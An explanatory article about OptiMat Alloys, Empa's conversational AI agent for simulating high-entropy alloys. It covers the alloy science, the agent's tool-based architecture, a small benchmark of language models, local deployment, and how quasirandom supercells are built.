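# OptiMat Alloys, a conversational AI agent that runs simulations of multi-metal alloys

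## High-entropy alloys, their simulation and what Empa announced

OptiMat Alloys is an AI agent that simulates alloys of several metals. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as how stiff an equal mixture of cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel would be, and the agent builds a model of the alloy, runs the calculation and writes up the result. Yang Hu and Vladyslav Turlo developed it at Empa, the Swiss Federal Laboratories for Materials Science and Technology, which announced it on 17 November 2026.

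### The announcement and the preprint before it

In the German press release, idw's *Der digitale Materialwissenschaftler* (2026), Empa calls the agent a kind of ChatGPT for materials, except that it is based on scientific findings and runs on the user's own computer. Researchers download it through OptiMat Chat, a platform that Hu and Turlo built for a series of such agents, of which OptiMat Alloys is the first. According to the English version of the release, AZoM's *Conversational AI Agent Automates Computational Simulations for Multi-Metal Alloy Discovery* (2026), agents for ceramics, metal oxides and amorphous materials (solids without a regular crystal structure) should follow. Turlo explains the project by saying that experimental researchers have no time to learn simulation software. The agent lets them run simulations without writing code or configuring complicated settings, and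 it returns figures, tables and text in the style of a publication.

The simulations run on the user's own computer, but the language model that reads the request usually does not. Hu and Turlo (2026), in *OptiMat Alloys*, recommend a model that runs on a cloud service. They also got a smaller model to work on a workstation with 16 GB of graphics memory, which keeps everything local but is less reliable.

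Their preprint first appeared on 24 April 2026, almost seven months before the announcement, and its second version is dated 1 May. Hu and Turlo also posted a data record with the same title on Materials Cloud, a public archive for computational materials science, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the files with credit. The record gives only the year 2026, but the May version of the preprint already refers readers to it for the quantum-mechanical reference calculations. The source code is on GitHub.

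The platform also appears in GGBA's *Empa in Thun splits into two labs for materials and metals* (2026), a news item of 7 September from the investment agency for western Switzerland. Its main subject is a reorganisation on 1 August, which explains why Hu's laboratory has one name in the preprint and another in the press release. Netzwoche's *KI macht komplexe Legierungen zugänglicher* (2026), which the Swiss IT magazine ran on 22 November, repeats Empa's text under the byline of Empa's Anna Ettlin. The press coverage in November therefore came from Empa and contains no outside assessment. The technical evidence is in the preprint, where the agent's developers tested it themselves.

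### What makes an alloy "high-entropy"

Many alloys consist of one or two main metals and a few additions that improve the properties. Bronze, for example, is copper with a little tin. A high-entropy alloy instead consists of four or more metals in roughly equal shares. Hu and Turlo mostly use a wider term, "multi-principal element alloy". Empa lists possible uses including structural and high-temperature parts, coatings, catalysts and magnetic components.

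The entropy in the name measures how many ways there are to distribute the atoms over the sites of the crystal. If the metals sit on the sites at random, and metal $i$ has the share $x_i$, the entropy of mixing per atom is

$$S = -k \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For copper with one tin atom in ten this comes to 0.33 $k$. For four metals in equal shares it is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 $k$, and for five it is 1.61 $k$. Entropy matters because a material at temperature $T$ settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is roughly its energy minus $T$ times its entropy. A large entropy of mixing can therefore hold together metals that would separate if energy alone decided, and it does so better the hotter the alloy is.

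Whatever the mixture, the atoms still have to stack in some regular pattern, and three patterns cover most metals:

- In a face-centred cubic crystal (FCC), atoms sit at the corners of a cube and in the middle of each face. Each atom touches twelve neighbours. Copper and nickel are FCC.
- A body-centred cubic crystal (BCC) has atoms at the corners and one in the centre of the cube, so that each atom has eight nearest neighbours and the packing is a little looser. Iron at room temperature, chromium and tungsten are BCC.
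- Hexagonal close-packed crystals (HCP) are as dense as FCC ones and also give each atom twelve neighbours, but the atomic layers repeat in a different order. Cobalt at room temperature is HCP.

The equal mixture of cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel, written CoCrFeNi, combines one HCP metal, two BCC metals and one FCC metal, but the alloy is FCC. The most common structure among the ingredients therefore doesn't reliably predict the structure of the alloy. Stiffness, density and thermal expansion all depend on that structure, so it is one of the first things a designer wants to know about a new mixture.

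### Counting the combinations

Hu and Turlo start their count from 67 metallic elements, which give 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 possible pairs and 9,657,648 possible sets of five. Each set is a "system", within which the metals' shares can vary. If the shares vary in steps of 1% and every metal gets at least 1%, the number of compositions is the number of ways to cut a row of 100 units into one piece per metal. Five metals need four cuts among the 99 gaps between units, which gives 3,764,376 compositions for every five-metal system.

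| Metals in the alloy | Systems from 67 metals | Compositions per system at 1% steps | All compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,211 | 99 | about 219,000 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 4,851 | about 232 million |
| 4 | 766,480 | 156,849 | about 120 billion |
| 5 | 9,657,648 | 3,764,376 | about 36 trillion |
| 8 | 6,522,361,560 | 14,887,031,544 | about 10²⁰ |

Hu and Turlo give a figure for eight metals that is many orders of magnitude higher than the one in the table. Direct counting at 1% steps does not reproduce it, but their argument does not depend on it.

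If anything, the table overstates the number of alloys worth testing, because most of its compositions contain far more of one metal than of the others. A common rule for high-entropy alloys requires each metal to make up between 5% and 35% of the alloy, which leaves about 553,000 of the 3.8 million compositions in a five-metal system. Two alloys that differ by 1% in one metal will also usually behave much alike, so there is little reason to make both. Trial and error would still take too long. A laboratory that made and tested a thousand alloys a day would need 26 years to try just one composition from each five-metal system.

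Researchers have studied only a tiny fraction of the possible alloys. Experimental reports cover about 1,000 compositions with four to ten elements, according to a 2019 study by Rickman and colleagues that Hu and Turlo cite. To measure thermodynamic coverage, Hu and Turlo checked 16 databases, as of October 2025, for Thermo-Calc, a commercial program that computes phase diagrams. These diagrams map which crystal structures, compounds or melts are stable at each composition and temperature. The program calculates them from free-energy formulas that specialists fit to measurements and calculations, one system at a time. Such assessments exist for 98.8% of metal pairs but only 0.0009% of four-metal systems, or about seven out of 766,480. Hu and Turlo found one assessed five-metal system, the Cantor alloy of cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel.

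These percentages count only systems that someone has assessed directly. Thermo-Calc can also give answers for other systems, and its users routinely extrapolate from pairs and triples of metals to larger mixtures. This works well for some alloys, but less well when four or five metals together behave in a way that no pair of them does. Without an assessment, there is little to check the extrapolation against.

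The Materials Project, one of the best-known large public databases of computed materials, covers less than 0.01% of possible alloy compositions, according to Hu and Turlo. Their main complaint about such databases, however, is that users can look up only what somebody has already computed. OptiMat Alloys would compute a missing entry on request and add it to a growing store of results.

### Energies from a computer

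The standard method for computing the energy of a set of atoms is density functional theory (DFT), which is based on quantum mechanics. Tracking every electron separately is impractical for all but the smallest systems, so DFT works with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, and finds the density with the lowest energy. The total energy and the force on every atom are then calculated from this density. A program can move the atoms in the direction of the forces until they come to rest.

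DFT needs no measurements of the alloy in question, which makes it especially useful for materials that nobody has made. Its results are not exact, because one part of the energy has to come from an approximate formula. It is also slow. The computing time for a conventional calculation grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. This is a problem for random mixtures, because a handful of atoms cannot represent four or five metals in disorder. OptiMat Alloys avoids most of this computing time by using universal potentials, which are neural networks trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces directly.

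The most important energy for an alloy is its formation energy, which is the alloy's energy per atom minus that of its pure metals in the same proportions. It is usually given in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom). The metals release energy when they mix if the value is negative and absorb energy if it is positive.

An alloy can form even if its formation energy is positive, as CoCrFeNi shows. With DFT, Hu and Turlo computed a formation energy of 77.9 meV/atom for the FCC alloy, so energy alone favours the separate metals. The entropy of mixing, 1.39 $k$ per atom, favours the alloy, and its contribution to the free energy exceeds 77.9 meV/atom above about 650 kelvin, or 380 °C. This rough estimate leaves out atomic vibrations and magnetism, and it compares the alloy only with the pure metals, although the metals could also form compounds with one another or split into two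 different mixtures. Still, it shows how an alloy can form at high temperature and then survive at room temperature, where the atoms move too slowly to separate.

### Language model, agent and tool call

Separate software does these physics calculations, not the language model. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. If it is asked for the formation energy of an unfamiliar alloy, it can produce a number that looks right but isn't based on a calculation. An agent gets around this weakness by letting the language model run other software. The model selects the program, supplies the inputs and receives the results.

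It does so through tool calls, structured instructions that each start one function with stated inputs. OptiMat Alloys has seven such functions. To answer the request about the stiffness of CoCrFeNi, the language model would first call the function that builds a model crystal, with the composition and structure type as inputs, and then pass the finished crystal to the function that computes stiffness. If the user has not mentioned a structure type, the agent asks for it, because no default would make sense. Ordinary scientific code runs the calculations, with most of its critical settings fixed in advance. GGBA said in September that the scientific outputs come from connected tools, databases and validated procedures, and not from the language model alone.

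"Alone" is fair there. The code produces the numbers, but the language model writes the interpretation, so a correct number can appear next to a wrong explanation.

### What the agent is for

For a given composition and structure, a user can ask for four groups of properties. The first is the formation energy and a related energy of mixing. The second is the spacing of the atoms and the density. The third is the full set of elastic constants, which describe how strongly the crystal resists stretching and shearing in each direction, and the averages an engineer would use for ordinary metal made of many small crystals. The fourth depends on temperature and includes heat capacity, thermal expansion and free energy. The agent accepts FCC, BCC and HCP structures, as well as two rarer ones, simple cubic and diamond.

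This list is narrower than the list of applications in Empa's announcement. It includes no measure of strength or of how well an alloy works as a catalyst, and Hu and Turlo state that electronic, optical and magnetic ground-state properties still require DFT. Elastic constants measure how much a metal temporarily deforms under a load. The load at which it bends permanently or breaks depends largely on defects and grain boundaries, which the agent's model crystals don't contain.

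Hu and Turlo describe the intended use as "computational exploration, screening, and hypothesis generation", which means ranking an alloy's possible structures, seeing how a property changes with composition, and picking out candidates for a DFT study or an experiment. They explicitly exclude definitive phase diagrams. The agent can compare the free energies of a random FCC mixture and a random BCC mixture of the same composition and report which is lower. A phase diagram would also require comparing every ordered compound that the metals might form and every way in which the alloy might split into regions of different composition. The structure with the lowest free energy in the agent's comparison may therefore be less stable than one that the comparison left out.

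Screening with the agent also has to be selective. Building one model of about 500 atoms and letting it settle takes 3 to 7 minutes on the graphics card that Hu and Turlo used. At that rate, a single card would need 21 to 50 years to model every composition of one five-metal system in 1% steps. Hu and Turlo instead want researchers who know which alloys they can make, and which ones look promising, to choose what the agent computes.

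That gives the user much of the responsibility, and descriptions of the agent conflict on this point. According to AZoM, the results go to experts for review, and Turlo, in GGBA's account, regards them as starting points for interpretation and for planning experiments, not as results to publish on their own. Yet the agent is meant for experimenters who lack the training to run such simulations themselves. They know their alloys but may not know when a simulated number is off, or why. Hu and Turlo address this by having the agent estimate its own errors. At one point in the preprint, they write that these estimates determine "whether users can trust the results without external validation", but they later call the method a practical first filter that does not replace DFT checks of the final candidates. The second description fits the intended use much better.

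## How a chat message becomes a simulation

OptiMat Alloys turns a loosely worded question into a calculation with many exact settings. A language model interprets the wording, and ordinary Python code handles nearly all of the settings.

### Five layers

Hu and Turlo divide the software into five layers, from the chat page down to the stored results:

- The interaction layer is the chat page, which runs in a web browser. It shows how far a running task has got and displays the results as tables, interactive charts and pictures of the atoms.
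- In the agent layer, the language model reads the request, picks tools, fills in their inputs and interprets what comes back. Hu and Turlo call this agent the "Scientist" and built it with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.
- The tools layer holds the seven functions that the agent can call.
- Below it, the computation layer does the physics. It places the atoms, relaxes the structure (moves the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish) and derives the properties.
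- The data layer is a database on the user's computer that keeps each result together with a record of how it came about.

Only the first two layers handle ordinary language. After that, the system passes along structured data: a function name, a composition, a structure type, and a few numbers. The two lowest layers would work just as well if a programmer called them from a script.

### The tools

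The seven tools cover structure generation, property calculation and database operations, and the preprint's supplement lists them all. In the main text, Hu and Turlo name two tools, `recompute_structure` and `generate_report`, and describe the others by what they do. The six jobs below are drawn from the main text and may not match the seven tools one to one.

| Job | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
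|---|---|---|
| Build an alloy | Composition, structure type, optional settings | A relaxed model crystal with its formation energy, density and atomic spacing |
| Search the database | Composition, structure type or other search terms | Matching results from earlier calculations |
| Compute stiffness | A stored structure | The elastic constants and averages for ordinary metal |
| Compute heat-dependent properties | A stored structure | Free energy, heat capacity and thermal expansion |
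| Repeat a calculation with another universal potential (`recompute_structure`) | A stored structure and the name of the potential | A new database entry and a comparison with the old one |
| Write a report (`generate_report`) | A stored structure | Pictures, property tables, data files and a bibliography of methods |

A single tool call can run many steps. When the agent calls `recompute_structure`, the code loads the stored atoms, switches to the other potential and relaxes the structure again. It then recalculates the energies, density and atomic spacing, saves everything as a new entry linked to the original, and returns the differences between the two. The language model supplies only the structure and the potential. Because the code handles the steps in between, the model can't skip one or run them in the wrong order.

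### One request from start to finish

If a user asks how stiff CoCrFeNi is, the agent first checks whether the request is within its scope. This one is, because OptiMat Alloys simulates solid alloys whose atoms are placed at random on the sites of a crystal, and it can compute their stiffness. A question about a ceramic should fail the check.

Next, the agent searches the database for an earlier result with the same structure type, a similar number of atoms and a composition that matches within a set tolerance. According to Hu and Turlo's methods section, the agent returns the stored result if it finds a match and starts a new calculation only if it doesn't. Elsewhere, they write that a request to generate a structure always produces a new one. Both statements can be true if the agent treats "what is the stiffness of" as a search and "generate" as an order. A user who wants a new calculation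 should therefore ask for one explicitly.

If the database has nothing suitable, the agent works out which tools it needs and which inputs are missing. In this case it asks the user for the structure type. The language model's training data may well have included the fact that CoCrFeNi is face-centred cubic, but the model is instructed to get the structure from the user and not to guess. This matters more for a new alloy, whose structure nobody knows, so the user has to choose one or request several and compare their energies.

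Once the user has replied "FCC", the agent calls the tool that builds the alloy and passes the result to the tool that computes stiffness. Raw simulation output goes straight to the database and the chat page, and later calls can refer to a structure by its identifier, so the language model doesn't have to copy the atoms' positions from one call to the next. This saves space in the model's context window, the limited number of tokens (short words or pieces of words) it can take in at a time. The positions of 500 atoms are 1,500 numbers. At three tokens per number, they would take up 4,500 tokens, more than the entire window of the smallest setup that Hu and Turlo tested. The model could also get some of the numbers wrong if it had to copy them.

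For a 500-atom model, building the structure takes a few minutes, and calculating its stiffness takes another 20 to 30 minutes with two of the three main potentials. A language model in the cloud responds in 5 to 10 seconds, so the physics calculations account for almost all of the waiting time.

If a tool fails or returns something physically impossible, the agent is supposed to tell the user and may suggest another approach. The code also runs several checks, so the agent doesn't have to spot every problem itself. One check compares the arrangement of atoms after relaxation with the structure type the user requested, and marks the structure as stable only if the match is at least 90%. A simulated crystal that started as FCC and collapsed into something else would fail this check, even if its energy looked normal.

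When the calculation succeeds, the agent returns the numbers with charts and a written interpretation. Its instructions also require it to end each completed task with a follow-up question, such as whether the user wants to compare the alloy with another structure type.

The agent can call the tools in whatever order a request requires, or answer from the database without running a simulation, but each tool always follows the same procedure. Hu and Turlo are therefore right that the system has no fixed pipeline, and AZoM is also right that it executes "predefined workflows", because that phrase describes the individual tools.

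### What the language model cannot change

Hu and Turlo's main design decision was to put the expertise into the tools. They wrote validated procedures and their critical parameters directly into the code, outside what they call the agent's "discretionary control". Turlo says in Empa's announcement that the agent uses the simulation tools according to best-practice protocols. Writing these protocols into the code enforces them every time, whereas a prompt asking a language model to follow good practice would work only most of the time.

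To build the model crystal, for example, the program has to decide how many times to repeat the crystal's basic unit in each direction. More repeats allow a closer match to the requested composition but make the calculation slower. A long, thin block can also distort the result because atoms interact with their own copies across the short side. A newcomer or a language model could easily get this wrong. The tool chooses the repeats itself, based on composition, number of atoms and shape together.

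Some of the remaining settings have no default, and others have a default that the agent may change for a particular calculation. The user sets the rest on the chat page, and they apply to the whole session.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | None | The user has to supply it |
| Structure type | None | The user has to supply it |
| Universal potential | ORB v3 | The user on the chat page, or the agent on request |
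| Target number of atoms | About 500 | The user on the chat page, with about 48 or 2,048 as alternatives |
| Attempts at finding a good random arrangement | One million | The agent, for example for alloys of five or more metals |
| Force at which relaxation stops | 0.001 eV/Å | The agent, for example to speed up a rough comparison |
| Lattice constant (the size of the crystal's repeating unit) | 0.0 | The user, by stating a value |

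The zero in the last row means that the user has not given a lattice constant. The tool then estimates a starting value from the pure metals and lets the crystal expand or shrink from there. For the number of attempts at a random arrangement, Hu and Turlo's preprint gives a default of one million in its description of the agent but ten million in its methods section. For reproducing a result, the code or the record of the calculation is a more reliable source for this number.

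When the user changes a session setting, the program inserts a note about it into the text that the language model receives. Otherwise, the agent might keep attributing results to a potential that is no longer in use. Each tool also comes with a description of its inputs, their permitted ranges and its outputs. Hu and Turlo call this "context engineering", which in practice means writing very good documentation, because the model will follow it literally.

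Fixed procedures make results easier to compare, since every alloy goes through the same steps. But if a procedure suits a particular alloy badly, the agent can't replace it with a better one, and a mistake in the code would affect every result in the same way. An expert can edit the source code, but most of the experimenters Empa built the agent for can't.

Fixed procedures also don't help if the input is wrong. The tools work with shares of atoms, but metallurgists often state compositions by weight. Equal weights of chromium and tungsten contain about 78% chromium atoms and 22% tungsten atoms, because a tungsten atom is much heavier. If the language model took "half chromium, half tungsten" to mean atoms when the user meant weight, the code would run without errors but return the properties of a different alloy. Before checking the physics, it is therefore worth checking the composition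 shown with the result to see whether the agent interpreted the request correctly.

### One agent or several

OptiMat Alloys has a single agent, the Scientist, whereas many earlier systems of this kind divide the work among several. Typically, one agent plans, others run particular tools, and a critic checks their work. MIT's *Automating alloy design with advanced AI that can produce its own data* describes one system for designing alloys, AtomAgents, in which multiple AI programs with specific skills work together.

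Hu and Turlo argue that the older multi-agent design made up for weaknesses that language models no longer have. Early models answered without working through the problem first. They made planning errors and invented facts, so it helped to have a second agent check the first. They also had short context windows and tended to lose track of instructions in long texts, so splitting the tools among several agents helped by keeping each set of instructions brief. Newer models reason at length before they answer, are trained to call tools, and have context windows approaching a million tokens. A single agent with a narrow task can therefore handle everything from reading the request to interpreting the results. It is also easier to debug, because its behaviour depends on one prompt and one set of tool descriptions, whereas with five agents a developer first has to find out which one went wrong.

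This is a plausible argument, but Hu and Turlo report no experiment that compares the two designs. They would need to give a single agent and a team of agents the same requests, tools and language model, then count the errors. Their test of language models, described below, shows that one agent can handle most of a short list of tasks, but not whether a second agent would have caught the remaining mistakes.

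Other developers still use several agents. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) describes a system of collaborating agents that runs complex simulations from start to finish. AlloyGraph, a platform for nickel-based superalloys, has one agent that analyses and another that reviews, according to AIRi's *AlloyGraph Launches as Open-Source AI Platform*. These examples show only that the field has not settled on using a single agent, since a team may keep a design because it works better or because the project began when models were weaker.

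A second agent might be useful in a system like AlloyGraph, whose two agents have to combine machine-learned predictions, physics-based estimates and experimental data that can contradict one another. OptiMat Alloys needs less judgement at the calculation stage, because it has only seven tools, most requests need just a few of them, and code compares the potentials. A reviewer would add little at this stage, since each tool call is either valid or not.

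Hu and Turlo found that the agent could draw contradictory conclusions from correct numbers when it interpreted results in writing. A second reading might catch such mistakes, but Hu and Turlo propose giving the agent access to reference material instead. Trying a reviewing agent as well would not be difficult, since AutoGen was designed for conversations among several agents.

On balance, a single agent is a sensible choice for a tool with such a narrow scope. It would be harder to justify if the agent also had to handle ceramics, oxides and amorphous materials, each with its own set of tools. Empa plans to build separate agents for these materials, which keeps each agent narrow. But a user asking about an alloy and its oxide coating would then need two agents and something to coordinate them.

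### Six language models on ten tasks

OptiMat Alloys has a single agent, so much depends on the language model behind it. The agent can use many models, either through the cloud services OpenRouter and Ollama Cloud or locally through Ollama's software. Hu and Turlo tested six models on ten tasks, of which seven were standard operations and three tested how the agent handles errors.

| Language model | Type | Score out of 100 |
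|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Reasoning | 95 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Reasoning | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conventional | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning, smaller | 90 |

The table lists the five models that Hu and Turlo name in the main text. They recommend GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as the default and run it through Ollama Cloud.

The OptiMat Alloys paper concludes that reasoning ability matters, because the three best models all reason before they answer and GPT-4.1 does not. The five-point gap between those models and GPT-4.1 comes mainly from one task, in which the user gives only part of a structure's long, random database identifier. The partial identifier is ambiguous, so the agent should ask which structure the user means, but GPT-4.1 called a tool too early.

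In practice, some structures will share the first four digits of their identifiers. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so four digits allow 65,536 combinations. The 491 structures that Hu and Turlo had in their database by April 2026 form about 120,000 pairs, so one would expect roughly two pairs to share their first four digits. An agent that picks one structure from such a pair without asking could report the properties of the wrong alloy, and the answer would look normal.

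Small differences in reliability also grow over a chain of tool calls. An agent that gets 95% of its calls right would complete a chain of four without an error 81% of the time. At 90%, this falls to 66%. So a five-point gap would matter if it reflected how often the models fail in everyday use.

Ten tasks are too few to establish that. By the usual statistical standard, a model that passed all ten could still fail about one task in four in the long run. To reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, Hu and Turlo would need more than 400 tasks for each. Language models can also respond differently when given the same request again, and the main text gives only one score per model. A test of this size can expose a clearly unsuitable model or a particular kind of request that causes trouble, and the ambiguous identifier is a useful example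 of the latter.

The evidence on reasoning is even weaker. GPT-4.1, the only one of the five models that doesn't reason, scored the same as GPT-OSS-20B, which does. The larger reasoning models scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B, which Hu and Turlo attribute to size. GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while the larger models have more than 100 billion. That may well be right, but with so few models, it is hard to separate the effects of size, reasoning and general quality.

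The prompt also affected the scores. GPT-OSS-20B reached 90 only after Hu and Turlo wrote detailed rules on what the agent covers, which tool to choose, how to combine tools and how to handle different requests. The larger reasoning models needed only a short prompt that assigned them the role of simulation assistant, with instructions to search the database first, interpret the results and end with a question. A score in this test therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a better prompt can partly compensate for a smaller model's limitations.

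All five models date from 2025 or the turn of 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the ranking is of little help to someone choosing a model in December 2026. Hu and Turlo expected this. They note that model capabilities change within months, and they treat the language model as a part that users can swap. The ten tasks will stay useful longer than the scores because anyone can run them on a newer model. But if the best models already score 95, the test will need harder tasks to tell their successors apart.

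### Running the language model locally

If the language model runs in the cloud, the provider receives the user's questions, including the alloy's composition, which a company may want to keep secret. A local model avoids this problem and works without an internet connection. It also stays the same until the user replaces it, whereas a cloud provider can change or withdraw a model without notice.

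Hu and Turlo tested GPT-OSS-20B locally, in a compressed form that needs at least 16 GB of memory. It scored 75 out of 100 with a context window of 4,096 tokens, while the same model scored 90 in their main comparison. This 15-point difference is larger than any gap between the five named models. Compression is unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI itself released the model in this format.

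The small context window was a large part of the problem. The tool descriptions must always be in the window, and they took up about 25% of it. That left around 3,070 tokens, or about 2,300 English words, for the agent's prompt, the user's questions, the model's reasoning, the tool results and the answers. Hu and Turlo found this adequate for single questions but impractical for longer conversations. Once the window is full, the beginning of the conversation no longer fits, so the model may not know what a user means by "do the same for the BCC structure".

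A small model needs detailed rules to work well, but a small local setup doesn't have space for them. A large model needs only a short prompt and has space left over.

Hu and Turlo think consumer hardware can run the simulations but not a local language model with a context window long enough for the full agent. They expect a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory to be enough, because it could fit a longer context window and a larger model.

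The language model and the simulation also share a graphics card, so a longer context takes up memory that a larger model crystal might need. If the language model doesn't fit on the card and has to run on the main processor, each response takes 5 to 9 minutes. The request about CoCrFeNi could easily need four responses, one each to search the database, build the alloy, start the stiffness calculation and write the answer. That would add 20 to 36 minutes, about as long as the stiffness calculation takes.

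The cloud is easier for users whose compositions are not confidential. It requires a free account, and the free models have a daily request limit. A laboratory that must keep its alloys private can run everything on one good workstation if it asks one simple question at a time and checks more carefully that the agent has called the right tool with the right inputs. It would probably need a data-centre GPU for longer conversations.

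## How a random mixture of metals is modelled with a few hundred atoms

The tool that builds the alloy model turns a composition and a structure type into a list of atoms and their positions. A grain of metal a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 10¹⁷ atoms, while the default model has about 500. How well the model represents the grain depends mainly on which metal goes on which site, but also on the model's size and shape.

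### A repeating block for an alloy that never repeats

The model crystal is a supercell, a block of 500 atoms that repeats endlessly in all three directions, so an atom on the right face has atoms from the left face as neighbours. Without this repetition, about half of the atoms would lie on the surface, where metals behave differently than in the interior.

Repeating the block causes no problem for a pure metal, because a real copper crystal repeats too, but the arrangement of elements in a random alloy does not. In the default model of CoCrFeNi, every atom has an exact copy 1.8 nanometres away, so any accidental pattern in the block repeats throughout the modelled crystal.

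Such patterns are common if a program simply puts metals on sites at random. *SimplySQS* (2025) warns that the result can deviate significantly from an ideal random alloy because the cell is finite. For example, a 48-atom FCC cell with equal shares of chromium and three other metals has 288 pairs of nearest neighbours, of which 18 should consist of two chromium atoms. Random filling typically misses this number by about 3, or 18%. In a 500-atom cell, which has 3,000 pairs, it typically misses by between 5% and 6%.

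Hu and Turlo's tool balances the cell's size, its composition and how closely its shape matches the crystal's basic unit. The cubic FCC unit contains four atoms, so repeating it five times in each direction gives 500 atoms, the default setting, and repeating it eight times gives 2,048, the large setting. The small setting of 48 atoms takes 12 units, which can't form a cube, and the most compact block they can form is 2 × 2 × 3 units. Along the block's two short sides, the atoms one unit to either side of any given atom are copies of each other, so they are always the same metal.

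### Rounding to whole atoms

A cell can contain only whole atoms, so the composition changes in steps of one divided by the number of atoms. With 54 atoms, a step is 1.85%. One of the six-metal alloys that Hu and Turlo modelled has the target composition 7.6Co–19.3Cr–8.4Fe–20.7Mo–9.1Ni–34.9W, in per cent of atoms. In a 54-atom BCC cell it becomes:

| Metal | Target | Exact share of 54 atoms | Atoms used | Resulting share | Error in percentage points |
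|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 7.6% | 4.10 | 4 | 7.41% | −0.19 |
| Chromium | 19.3% | 10.42 | 10 | 18.52% | −0.78 |
| Iron | 8.4% | 4.54 | 5 | 9.26% | +0.86 |
| Molybdenum | 20.7% | 11.18 | 11 | 20.37% | −0.33 |
| Nickel | 9.1% | 4.91 | 5 | 9.26% | +0.16 |
| Tungsten | 34.9% | 18.85 | 19 | 35.19% | +0.29 |

All errors are below one percentage point, as Hu and Turlo say, but the model contains 10% more iron than the target. It also has equal amounts of iron and nickel, although the target has more nickel than iron.

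Rounding each metal's atom count separately doesn't always give the right total. Hu and Turlo's second six-metal alloy has the target 38Co–10.2Cr–15Fe–8.4Mo–21.3Ni–7.1W, which would round to 56 atoms for 54 sites. The percentages they report correspond to 21, 5, 8, 5, 11 and 4 atoms. Rounding every count down and giving the three remaining sites to the metals with the largest fractional parts produces the same numbers.

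In a cell of about 500 atoms, replacing one atom with another metal changes the composition by 0.2 percentage points, and the typical rounding error is 0.1 percentage points or less. This precision matters when studying how a property changes with composition. In a 54-atom cell, two alloys that differ by 1% in one metal can round to the same set of atoms, so any difference between their results would come only from how the atoms are arranged.

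### Quasirandom structures

In *Special quasirandom structures* (1990), Alex Zunger and colleagues proposed filling the sites so that the neighbour statistics match those of an infinite random alloy as closely as the cell allows. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that such a structure is not literally random. A program selects it because its averages look random. Even small cells of this kind reproduce the most important averages far better than random filling does.

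The statistics refer to shells of neighbours. In an FCC crystal, an atom has 12 nearest neighbours in its first shell and 6 next-nearest neighbours in its second. For an alloy of two metals, A and B, one can give every A atom the value +1 and every B atom −1, then multiply the values of the two atoms in each pair. The product is +1 if both atoms are the same metal and −1 if they differ. The average over all pairs in shell $s$ is the pair correlation $\Pi(s)$. In a random alloy it equals $(x_A - x_B)^2$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the shares of the two metals, so it is zero when the shares are equal.

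OptiMat Alloys then looks for the arrangement with the smallest total mismatch:

$$\Phi = \sum_s w_s\,\bigl(\Pi_{\text{actual}}(s) - \Pi_{\text{random}}(s)\bigr)^2$$

The weights $w_s$ are 1.0 for the first shell and 0.5 for the second.

The smallest cubic FCC cell, with two A atoms and two B atoms, shows how this works. Each atom has 4 nearest neighbours of its own metal and 8 of the other, so the first correlation is (4 − 8)/12 = −1/3. All 6 second neighbours are copies of the atom itself, so the second correlation is +1. The mismatch is therefore

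$$\Phi = 1.0 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + 0.5 \times 1^2 \approx 0.61$$

Every way of placing two A and two B atoms in this cell gives the same value, so a better match requires a larger cell. Two cubes stacked on top of each other have four layers of two atoms each, which can be filled as AA, AB, BB and BA. Of the 48 nearest-neighbour pairs, 24 join atoms of the same metal and 24 join atoms of different metals, so the first correlation is exactly zero, as in a random alloy. The second falls to +1/3 and the total mismatch to about 0.06.

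In this cell, half of the atoms have 8 neighbours of their own metal and 4 of the other, and the rest have 4 of their own and 8 of the other. The average is an even split, as in a random alloy, but the atoms in a real random alloy have much more varied surroundings. A larger cell can include more of that variety.

One number per shell is not enough for more than two metals, because four metals form ten kinds of pair and six form 21. *Models of configurationally-complex alloys made simple* (Gehringer, Friák and Holec, 2023) describes sqsgenerator, a program that Hu and Turlo cite for this step. It scores each kind of pair with a Warren–Cowley parameter, which compares the number of neighbours of one metal around another with the number expected in a random alloy. *SimplySQS* points out that sqsgenerator users have to specify the supercell themselves, whereas OptiMat Alloys chooses it for them.

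### Searching by trial and error

The 54 atoms in the table above can be arranged in about 4 × 10³⁴ ways, far too many to check, so a Monte Carlo search tries arrangements at random instead. *On the miscibility gap in tungsten-based alloys* (2023) describes the usual version, in which the program starts with a random filling and improves it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program might swap two atoms of different metals, which leaves the composition unchanged, and recalculate the mismatch. It keeps the swap if the mismatch falls, and it also keeps some swaps that increase the mismatch so that the search doesn't get stuck in a mediocre arrangement.

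Hu and Turlo call one million attempts the default and say it is typically adequate for up to four metals. They also give a figure of ten million, next to the shell weights, which is most likely the setting they used for their own calculations. Either number covers only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so each run ends with a different arrangement and the computed properties vary a little from run to run.

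Hu and Turlo's formula covers only pairs of atoms in the first two shells. *Multicomponent multisublattice alloys, nonconfigurational entropy and other additions* (2009), which describes the widely used alloy toolkit ATAT, recommends considering groups of three or more atoms as well. The weights also suit FCC better than BCC. Second neighbours are 41% farther away than first neighbours in an FCC crystal but only 15% farther in a BCC crystal, where they should probably have more than half the first neighbours' weight.

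These simplifications matter less in a large cell, where groups of three atoms come close to random statistics on their own. *Machine Learning Potentials for Alloys* (2025) suggests quasirandom structures of 30 to 50 atoms and warns that a perfect match may not exist at a given size. OptiMat Alloys can use ten times as many atoms because its universal potentials are much faster than DFT.

### A starting size from Vegard's law

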